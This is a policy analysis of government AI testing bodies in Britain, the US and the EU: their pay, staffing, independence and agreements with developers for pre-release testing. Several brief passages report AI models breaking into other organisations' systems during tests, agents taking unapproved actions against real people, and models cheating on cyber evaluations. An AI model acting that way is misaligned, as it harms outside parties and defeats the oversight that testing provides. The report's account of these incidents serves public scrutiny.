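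The office has grown since then, but more slowly than it planned. In 2025 it had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year. A Commission vice-president put the total at just over 140 in 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That was about 20 fewer than planned, though the office may have hired all 35 people and lost others. More than 40 of the staff were in the safety unit, and most of these had technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security.

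### Comparing pay for a mid-level post

The table below compares pay for a researcher or engineer with several years of experience. The British figure is for Level 5, converted at the October 2026 rate of about $1.34 to the pound. The American figure comes from a single advertisement open to both mid-level and senior applicants. Transformer gives only general figures for the EU and the companies.

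| Employer | Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Level 5 technical staff, August 2026 | $141,000–$154,000 |
| US center | Member of Technical Staff, February 2026 | $121,785–$197,200 |
| EU AI Office | Range of advertised posts, 2025 | $55,000–$120,000 |
| Top AI companies | Technical staff, 2025 estimate | Can exceed $1 million |

A company pay package of $1 million is about seven times the midpoint of the British government salary range, six times the American midpoint and eleven times the European one. These ratios are probably too high for a typical mid-level engineer. The company figure is what technical staff at the best-paying firms can earn, and it usually includes shares, whose value can fall. The government figures include only salaries, not pensions.

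The EU figures also look worse than they are, because EU staff pay little tax. A 2024 advertisement for technology specialists, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, estimated take-home pay at €4,180 a month, or about €50,000 a year, for someone with two years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner. A junior recruit to the UK institute on £70,000 would keep about £51,000 (€58,000) after income tax and national insurance but before pension contributions. The pay gap between London and Brussels is therefore fairly small for junior staff. London's advantage is mostly in pay for more experienced people, whom a testing body needs to design new evaluations and interpret the results.

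### Whether mission and access make up for lower pay

No government body comes close to matching the companies' pay, so all of them advertise other benefits. The UK institute offers early access to models, computing power, freedom to publish and a direct line to the prime minister's office. The US center calls itself a startup within government and has an office in San Francisco, so people can join without leaving the city where many of them already work. The AI Office advertises the chance to deal directly with developers and enforce the law.

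These attractions work for some people. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to join the UK institute, where he became chief scientist, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI. The AI Office hired Simon Möller from Google. People who leave such employers for government probably give up a lot of money, so something else must matter to them. But a few well-known recruits are little evidence of how many others turned down an offer or never applied.

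The candidates the AI Office lost had applied for jobs with published salaries, so many of them were presumably willing to accept the pay. According to Uuk, they dropped out because hiring took too long. Faster decisions might therefore bring in more people than a modest raise would, at least among those who already want to work in government.

It is harder to tell which attraction matters most. The UK institute had about 90 technical staff by August 2025, less than two years after its founding, and Transformer contrasted this with the AI Office's difficulties. But the institute also had more money, higher pay for experienced staff and far looser nationality rules. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, credited its freedom from normal government bureaucracy. Uuk pointed out that many of the institute's staff may work only on advanced models and are not part of a regulatory system. Because of these differences,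 the comparison cannot show how much early access to models contributed.

Acceptance rates for job offers and people's reasons for refusing them would be more useful evidence, but none of the three bodies appears to publish these. The AI Office's 2027 hiring may provide some. Since August 2026 the office has been able to require developers to give it access to their models, which makes its jobs more influential than they were in 2025, while the citizenship rule and the slow application process have stayed the same. If the office now fills its technical posts easily, that would suggest influence and access can make up for considerable drawbacks.

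## Keeping staff, using outside experts and protecting independence

A testing body also has to keep the staff it hires. If staff stay for T years on average and each departure leaves a post empty for v years, the average share of posts empty is v ÷ (T + v). Suppose staff stay for two years and refilling a post takes six months, which is possible even through the faster US hiring routes. A fifth of posts would then be empty, or about seven of the 33 that the US center could afford in 2026. If staff stayed for four years, about four would be empty. The formula counts every post equally, but losing a director, or the only person who knows how a certain biology test works, can delay everyone else's work.

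Retention bonuses can help a little. US federal agencies may pay up to 25 percent of salary to an employee who is likely to leave. At the top of the center's advertised pay range, the bonus would be $49,300 a year, so paying it to all 33 people would cost at most about $1.6 million. But staff would still earn far less than at an AI company, and a bonus could not have prevented the removal of the center's director in April 2026.

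### Turnover at the top of the US center

The center's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration, and later joined Anthropic. In the following weeks NIST dismissed dozens of employees still in their trial period. Such cuts especially affect young organisations because so many of their staff are recent hires. The center does not appear to have published how many people it lost that year.

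In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, but the department says in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) that Burns was still completing the entry process when the department "decided to move in a different direction". MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reports that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic.

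The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the administration had designated the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". None of these accounts mentions any objection to Burns's technical ability.

Chris Fall took over the same month. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He resigned on July 20, after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official who said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. The department's April statement, as The Daily Signal quoted it, had called Fall "the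 next Director".

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its director two weeks earlier, so he ran both the center and its parent institute. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November, almost four months later, the Associated Press story on ABC News reported that the post was still vacant. The vacancy may also affect developers, since a company negotiating a testing agreement can't know who will be in charge when its next model is ready.

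### Moving closer to the White House

The October plan would have moved three senior people to the White House to report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to Reuters, a White House official explained the plan by saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. Three people would be about a tenth of a staff of 33, and probably a much larger share of those with the experience to lead an evaluation.

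A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press about an informal reporting line. It is unclear whether this was the plan in practice or a substitute for it, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Without a published order, Congress and the developers cannot easily find out who approves a finding or who can hold one back.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center had lacked influence where it was. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with influence over the president.

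That struggle also weakens the case for the move. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes several officials involved in AI policy, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles, and reports a clash between Bessent and Cairncross. In October the president also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the coordinator of federal AI policy. Reporting to Kratsios and Cairncross would therefore leave the center answering to two officials among many, with no guarantee that the others would listen.

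So far the critics have more evidence. Cairncross and other officials told the center in June to stop publishing its model assessments, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo. The extra money had not arrived by November. But no public report describes anyone changing a finding.

Congress could make the center harder to sideline. The House science committee's bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the center's role into law, and Transformer suggests that the stability might attract more talent. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting business can conflict with safety. A law that only confirmed the center's existence would still let a president replace its director after four days. A fixed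 term for the director and a duty to publish would address the events of 2026 more directly.

### What the center stopped publishing

The June instruction was to pause public reports on model reviews while the administration carried out its June 2 order on classified testing. Gizmodo links the pause to worries that people could misuse advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

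By November the Associated Press was reporting, too broadly, that the center "has stopped publishing its research". CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, is dated July 8, and NIST released it on July 17. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Overall, the model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, and in cyber tasks it was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from four months earlier.

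In the same month, the center and the UK institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The center later posted about GLM-5.3, released in August, and about how to prepare for incidents during training and testing. On November 24 it issued draft guidance on measuring uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

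The posts since June cover Chinese models and testing methods, and none assesses an American model. The GLM-5.2 report includes American models only for comparison. This is consistent with a pause that covers American models, or perhaps all models the center sees before release, but not Chinese models that anyone can download. Alternatively, officials may have relaxed a wider pause within weeks.

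Little had been published before June either. The latest report devoted to testing an American model on the center's list of NIST posts appears to be a joint pre-release test with the UK institute, from when the US body was still called the AI Safety Institute. The June instruction may therefore have blocked future reports more than it ended a regular series.

Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued in a June 30 letter that published findings help outside researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The GLM-5.2 report appeared 17 days later, but there is no evidence that the letter prompted it.

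Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, complained in August that even the center's reports on Chinese models had become narrower. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the center to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna cites press reports that the center's latest assessments left those findings out.

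Testing bodies have good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model found a browser flaw could help an attacker, and developers share trade secrets with testers. But a body can withhold such details and still publish its main conclusions and methods. If it publishes nothing about a model, outsiders cannot check its work or notice that someone has softened a conclusion. Researchers also build their reputations on published work, so a long pause in publishing would give them another reason to leave.

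### Leadership and retention in Britain

The UK institute's leadership has also been somewhat unsettled. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. However, the institute's influence depends less on who holds that post because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

Britain also plans to move its testers closer to the head of government, by transferring them to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, so closeness alone does not explain critics' objections to the American arrangement. The British AI Security Institute has continued to publish, including a 2026 report on unapproved actions its own agents took against real people and organisations. An institute that publishes its own embarrassing failures is probably under less pressure to hide a developer's failures.

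There are no public figures for how many people leave the institute each year. Its technical staff grew from about 90 in August 2025 to more than 100, but that is a net change, so many people could also have left in that time.

The contracts of the 15 people on the Civil Service Commission's 2025 list run out in 2027. These people could make up as much as 15 percent of the institute's technical staff. To keep them longer, the institute will have to obtain extensions or have them compete for permanent jobs.

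### Staff who come from developers and may return

Many of the people best able to test frontier models learned how at the companies that build them. They may still own shares in a former employer, have friends there, or hope to go back. If the White House removed Burns simply for having worked at Anthropic, it applied a blunt rule. The same rule, applied to every developer, would also have excluded Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung in Britain, Simon Möller at the EU AI Office, and Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher whom Transformer describes as the US center's head of AI safety.

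Governments normally use narrower rules. Divestment means selling shares that create a conflict of interest. Recusal means staying out of particular decisions or tests. A cooling-off period is a set time during which someone may not deal with a former employer, or faces limits on which new jobs they can take or what they can do in them.

**Divestment.** US criminal law bars federal employees from working on a matter that could affect their financial interests, or those of a spouse or minor child. Small holdings are exempt, up to a limit of $15,000 in a listed company that is directly involved in the matter. Anyone with more has to sell or stay out of the work. Employees who sell to comply can postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest the money in government bonds or diversified funds.

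The larger cost is usually the loss of shares that the person does not yet own. Companies grant shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years, and people who leave early lose the rest. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned over safety concerns in September 2026, left two months before any of his shares vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon did not leave for a government job, but a recruit to a testing body would face the same loss. Someone halfway through a four-year grant worth $2 million would give up $1 million, about five years' pay at the top of the US center's advertised range.

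Vested shares can also be a problem if the company is not publicly traded, since a tester who owns them may have to wait for the company to allow a sale. Until then, the tester cannot work on that company's models. The tester might also have to avoid working on rivals' models, because a bad result for a competitor could raise the value of the shares.

**Recusal.** Even if they own no shares in a former employer, new federal employees should normally stay out of matters involving it for one year. Ethics officials can make an exception if the government's need for the person outweighs doubts about impartiality. The period is two years if the former employer made an unusual payment of more than $10,000 when the employee left, so a company that lets a departing researcher keep unvested shares could make that person less useful to the government.

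Recusal deters few candidates but reduces what a small team can do. By the earlier estimate, a center with $15 million has about seven people to monitor the field and run evaluations. If three of them came from the same developer in the past year, only four can test that developer's next model, and the three excluded are the ones who know its systems best. In a team of 39, recusing three people would have little effect.

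**Cooling off after government.** American law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they worked on. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year, but the center's advertised salaries for ordinary technical staff are too low for this rule to apply to them. Neither rule stops a tester from joining a developer as a researcher. Britain and the EU can go further by attaching conditions to a former official's new job for up to two years after they leave.

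Stricter exit rules would deter the most candidates. Government testing jobs often last two to four years, so almost everyone who takes one has to consider their next job, and most of the obvious employers are developers. A one-year ban on working for any developer could put off people who would willingly have sold their shares. But the hope of a future job is the hardest conflict to remove. US law requires government employees to stop working on a company's affairs once they start negotiating a job with it, but a tester might go easy on an attractive employer long before that. The hope of a job could also make testers more thorough, since finding a serious flaw is a good way to impress a company. Having colleagues from different backgrounds review each result would guard against favouritism without deterring recruits.

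### What outsiders can do

Outside experts can fill gaps faster than new employees, and private evaluators are already doing similar work. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how the security company Irregular ran the model on its own computers through three sets of tests, from short technical tasks to open-ended searches for flaws in real targets. The US center tested the same model, so readers can compare two independent assessments. Neither organization needed the developer's permission, because anyone can download the model.

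Contractors are harder to bring in when the model is unreleased. The developer has to trust another organisation with its secrets, and the contractor may already work for that developer, as METR and others do under separate access arrangements. An evaluator that earns much of its income from developers has a conflict of interest like that of an employee who owns shares in one. Federal purchasing rules require agencies to avoid or reduce such conflicts, but few firms can do this work, and excluding those with developer clients might leave hardly any.

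Academic partners are better suited to work that can take months, such as developing statistical methods or running studies in which volunteers attempt a task with and without a model. The center has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit. Such agreements let a federal laboratory share staff, equipment and facilities with a partner but not pay it, so they cost the center little but suit only partners with their own funding.

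The US Energy Department's national laboratories can handle secrets that universities cannot, because they have scientists with security clearances and secure computers. Under its NIST mandate, the center must work with that department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The case for using the laboratories is clearest for nuclear weapons, because much of the knowledge needed to write a test or judge whether an answer is dangerous is classified. However, the laboratories have other work, and the center can't order them to set it aside when a model arrives for testing.

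The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who can warn the AI Office about dangerous models, help it develop tests and carry out evaluations for it. Panel members must be independent of AI developers. This protects the panel's credibility but excludes current company staff, who often know the newest models best. Part-time experts are also a poor substitute for employees when a test has to start within days.

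The draft Great American AI Act would rely much more on outsiders. The US center would license and oversee private auditors, and frontier developers would need an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The center would then need fewer people to run tests and more who could recognise a bad audit. If developers also chose and paid their auditors, lenient auditors could win more business, so the center would have to watch for leniency.

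The table below suggests a division of labour.

| Work | Who can do it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Writing test questions in a specialist field | Contractors, academics | Staff check the questions and keep them secret |
| Studies with human volunteers | Universities, contractors | Enough time before the results are needed |
| Running standard tests | Contractors | Developer's consent if the model is unreleased |
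| Tests that use classified knowledge | National laboratories, cleared staff | Secure computers |
| Choosing what to test and setting thresholds | Government staff | Independence from developers |
| Negotiating access and protecting developers' secrets | Government staff | Continuity from one model to the next |
| Interpreting results and advising ministers | Government staff | Ability to inspect the raw record of a test |

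US policy reserves "inherently governmental" decisions for officials, so a contractor could measure a model's abilities but could not decide how the government should respond. A testing body also needs at least a few employees who are skilled enough to run the tests themselves, even if it usually hires contractors to do so. The UK institute found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and a body that received only final scores from a contractor could have missed it.

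## Getting developers to agree to testing before release

Because testing is voluntary in Britain and the United States, officials have to persuade developers to provide unreleased models. They have tried joint pledges, agreements with individual companies, an executive order and public pressure. Most leading American developers now take part in some form.

### What a developer weighs

Governments can offer companies expertise they cannot easily get elsewhere, such as on whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the US center's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across government can take part.

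A developer can also tell customers and the public that a government has tested its model. That reassurance probably became more valuable in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. But until the US center resumes publishing, outsiders depend on the developer's account of what the testers found.

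Government contracts are another possible reward. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* advises that companies that join the early-access scheme in the June 2026 order could be better placed to win contracts. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* suggests that the government's cyber benchmarks may later shape its purchasing standards. Both are law firms' predictions, and no contract is publicly known to have depended on testing.

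Finally, developers may agree to testing because a voluntary system that seems to work gives legislators less reason to pass a compulsory one. This motive is hard to document, because few companies would admit to it.

The most obvious drawback for developers is delay. If a developer expects its new model to be the best on the market for four months, a 30-day wait uses up a quarter of that time. The delay is shorter if officials can test while the company finishes its own checks. Leaks are a second worry, since each additional person with access to an unreleased model could steal it or describe it to others.

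Test results can also create legal trouble for developers. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A government report that identified a flaw before release could help a claimant show that the company knew about it, but asking for an outside test could also help the company show that it had taken care.

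A developer may also fear that a bad test result would lead to restrictions like those on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026. The US center's tests, however, seem to have mattered little in that case.

A developer's decision may also depend on what it expects its rivals to do. Suppose two developers compete, and government testing is worth 3 units to each developer that takes part. A developer that joins alone loses 5 units because its rival launches first, leaving it 2 worse off, while the rival gains 2. If both refuse, neither gains anything. Each developer therefore does better by joining if it expects its rival to join (3 rather than 2), and by refusing if it expects its rival to refuse (0 rather than −2). As a result, companies could all take part or all stay out.

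If the gain from being the only one to stay out rises from 2 to 4, each developer does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Both would still prefer joint testing to none, but they would need outside pressure to agree to it. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a government might care a lot about a single holdout.

### Pledges and early agreements, 2023 to 2025

The first promises came in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The promise applied only to models more powerful overall than the company's current best, and companies intended to keep it until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. It was broad enough that a company could meet it by hiring private testers, without showing a government anything.

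In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised early or priority access to their models. That November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, leading developers and several governments agreed that governments should have a role in testing models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding.

In April 2024 Politico reported that the British institute was still not getting most of this access. OpenAI and Meta had not let it test their coming models, and Anthropic was still discussing how testing could work. Only Google DeepMind had provided something close to pre-release access. The pledges did not specify which version of a model a company would deliver, how early, or who would protect its secrets, so a company could put off testing without openly breaking its word. The institute was also only a few months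 old, which may explain some of the delay. That June, Anthropic gave it a model before release.

The US center instead negotiated with companies one at a time. In August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after release. The companies also agreed to joint research on risks and safeguards.

That same week, California's legislature was passing a strict AI safety bill, which the governor later vetoed. OpenAI had opposed the bill and argued for federal rules instead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement with the US center and said it was important for testing to happen at the national level. That is fairly good evidence that OpenAI saw federal testing as an alternative to state law, though it doesn't show that the bill caused the agreement.

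Britain has since signed non-binding memoranda of understanding, which tend to cover other business as well as safety. The government's 2025 memorandum with Anthropic was largely about using AI in public services. Its July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covered investment and government use of AI, as well as sharing more technical information with the UK institute. In December 2025 Google DeepMind agreed a research partnership with the institute that includes access to the company's proprietary models.

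Combining these subjects gives a company a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the government, even if no contract depends on testing. It also creates a risk for the testers, because a ministry that wants a company's investment may be slower to complain when a model arrives late.

### The May 2026 agreements and the pressure on Meta

On May 5, 2026, the US center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover evaluations before release, further assessments afterwards and security research. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The center had renegotiated those partnerships to match the Trump administration's priorities.

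The center said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on still-unreleased models. The agreements also cover models already on the market, so the total is not a count of pre-release tests. The evaluations show that the partnerships survived the change of administration in 2025, when Axios had expected the center to turn from safety towards speeding up AI.

The announcement came one day after reports that the administration was considering whether to require government clearance for new models. The companies must have been negotiating for longer than a day, but they may have already known what officials were considering. The Commerce Department later removed web text about the agreements, but OpenAI and Google both worked with the government on models they released in July, and the removal alone does not show that any agreement ended.

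In June, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the administration was pushing Meta to submit its models and that Meta was the only major American developer still holding out. *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026) linked the request to growing concern about the technology's safety and security.

Meta responded *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* rather than defend staying out. Hale (2026) used that quote as the headline of an article published the same day as the other two. Six weeks later, Meta attended the White House meeting on the new testing framework. The companies at that meeting agreed to the proposed arrangement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

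That is probably the outcome of the June pressure, but the US center does not appear to have announced an agreement with Meta like those it has with the other five companies. Agreeing to a voluntary framework also does not commit a company to submit any particular model.

### What the June order asks of developers

The executive order of June 2, 2026 created a second route to testing, alongside the US center's agreements. The White House gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, 60 days to design it. They only had to consult NIST, the US center's parent agency.

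A developer starts by asking the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access under agreed rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider theft. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

The partners are supposed to use the model for defence. A bank or power company could use it to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals have a similar tool. The developer gets some influence over who these early users are, which Linklaters counts among the advantages of joining.

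Officials have a reason to keep the threshold secret. A published list of tests would show hostile governments which abilities worry the United States most, and would let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. But when the threshold is secret, a company can't tell on its own whether its model qualifies. It has to approach the government first, and may have to reveal a good deal about the model to get an answer.

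The threshold measures only cyber abilities. A model that was weak at hacking but unusually helpful for making a biological weapon would fall outside the scheme, so the government would depend on the US center's separate agreements to test it before release.

The order allows testing for up to 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe the window as up to 30 days before public release. If partners had a model for two weeks before the public did, the government could start testing as early as 44 days before the public launch. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that provided a model for only three days would still comply.

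Taft reports that an earlier draft allowed a longer window of 90 days, which would take up three quarters of a four-month lead. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the draft "nearly identical" to the final order, so the window may have been the main change. President Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 but called off the ceremony. He said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead in AI, in remarks quoted by binarybreakaway (2026) in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*.

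The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licences, clearance or permits for new models. This should reassure developers that handing over a model for testing does not let officials block its release. But the clause limits only that section, and the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The administration used export controls against Anthropic's models in the same month.

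Developers get less legal protection than they might expect, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on other laws or a separate contract, so the detailed terms of the framework matter a great deal.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The White House said it was also talking to "many more" companies. It presented the framework to industry staff on August 4.

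It is unclear how much Anthropic, OpenAI and Google influenced the final text. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the meeting that these three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. The two accounts could both be true if the three had seen only an earlier draft.

*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those at the meeting. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. The smaller firms may have attended only part of the event.

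The White House did not plan to publish the document, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on September 10. The public therefore knows its contents through leaks. Nolan reported that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and present national security risks. Her source said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

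The government reportedly wants models that are nearly ready for launch, and several agencies will share the review. Testing a nearly finished model means the results apply to what the public will use. But the wait then comes when delay hurts the developer most, and there is little time left to fix whatever the testers find.

During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. The developer's own employees might also have only limited access to it. That restriction could be expensive, because developers use their unreleased models for their own work. It could also improve safety, since an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

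Smaller developers have two main complaints. Those that officials did not brief have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they have not seen. They also fear that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed, which would favour the large developers that officials did brief. Developers of open-weight models are especially worried because the framework seems to leave them out, and some do not know whether they could submit a model.

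The complaint about secrecy is the stronger one. Officials can keep the cyber tests classified and still publish how to apply, who reviews a model and how they protect it. The order does not classify the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The fear about customers is plausible but depends on how developers advertise. The government has published no list of reviewed models, so buyers would learn of a review mainly from the company selling the model. Some observers think open-weight developers could even benefit from being left out, because they would face no delay. But leaving them out is a serious gap for the public, since nobody can recall open-weight models after release.

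Outside critics disagree about what is wrong with the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and fears that the government will have too much control. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations fears that it will have too little, and objected that the country can't regulate such an important technology with secret and voluntary rules. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised the hidden criteria and the unnamed trusted partners. Outsiders can't tell whether Thierer or McGuire is right about government control without seeing the text.

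The secrecy could affect Britain too. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) left unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. If American officials help choose who sees a covered model early, they might be able to delay the UK institute's access even when the developer is willing. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

### What the September accord adds

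On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea at a state dinner and circulated the draft. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it.

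The accord has fewer than 400 words and four main commitments, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and use. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

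The accord does not require a test before release, and a company could meet all four commitments without giving the government a model or contacting the US center. The accord's auditors would examine whether the company's controls work, not what the model can do.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed some in December with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates:

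| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The accord requires the companies to hire auditors by the end of the year, but it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish and includes no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", as quoted in AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The French lawyer Eric Barbry told AFP that companies can't simply ignore such codes, particularly while demands for regulation are growing.

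Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already doing some of what they committed to, or had previously promised to do it. The main addition for them is a public promise that journalists and investors can check against a date.

The accord may even make government testing less attractive. A developer that mainly wants credibility can now cite a private auditor that it chose and pays. But the accord could also help, because a company with an internal safety team and a board committee will find it easier to prepare a model for outside testers. It is too early to know which effect is larger.

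The accord probably reduced the pressure for a law, at least for a time. A week before the signing, more than 20 countries had called for compulsory testing of the most advanced models, though the United States and Britain did not join them. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposed. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time".

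### Which inducements worked

Developers rarely explain why they agreed to testing, so most of the judgements below are inferences from what happened and when.

| Developer | Step towards government testing | Most likely inducement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US agreement, 2024 | Federal testing as an alternative to state law | Altman's statement, timing |
| Anthropic | US agreement, 2024 | Expert help and credibility | Inference from its stated concern about AI risks |
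| Google DeepMind | Early British access by 2024; US agreement, 2026 | Ties to Britain, then fear of stricter US rules | Inference from location and timing |
| Microsoft | US agreement, 2026 | Government custom and fear of stricter rules | Inference from its business and timing |
| xAI | US agreement, 2026 | Unclear | Timing only |
| Meta | Reported consent to the framework, 2026 | Direct pressure as the last holdout | Press reports, Meta's response |

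The evidence that pressure worked is strongest for Meta. It had stayed out while five competitors joined, and officials pressed it to sign. On the day this pressure was widely reported, Meta said it hoped to do so. This fits the earlier example, in which refusing becomes less attractive once rivals have joined. But Meta may have been about to sign anyway, and the reports may simply have come at the end of a slow negotiation.

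Expertise probably matters more for keeping developers involved than for getting them to agree to testing in the first place, because a company can't know how useful a government's testers are until it has worked with them. The UK institute's skill at finding weaknesses probably helped it get deeper access from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it had little track record when each company first agreed to testing.

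Microsoft's case suggests that companies don't simply sign whatever the White House proposes. It agreed to government testing in May and attended the September lunch, but did not sign the accord. Nvidia signed the accord but has no publicly announced testing agreement. We can only guess at the reasons. Nvidia may have signed because it mainly sells chips, so the accord affects it little. Microsoft may have agreed to testing because it sells a great deal of software to the government, which gives it more reason to cooperate with official testers.

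The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June may have done more than any benefit on offer to persuade other developers to agree to testing. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google announced on July 21 that it had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Both companies already had agreements with the US center, so they might have done so anyway.

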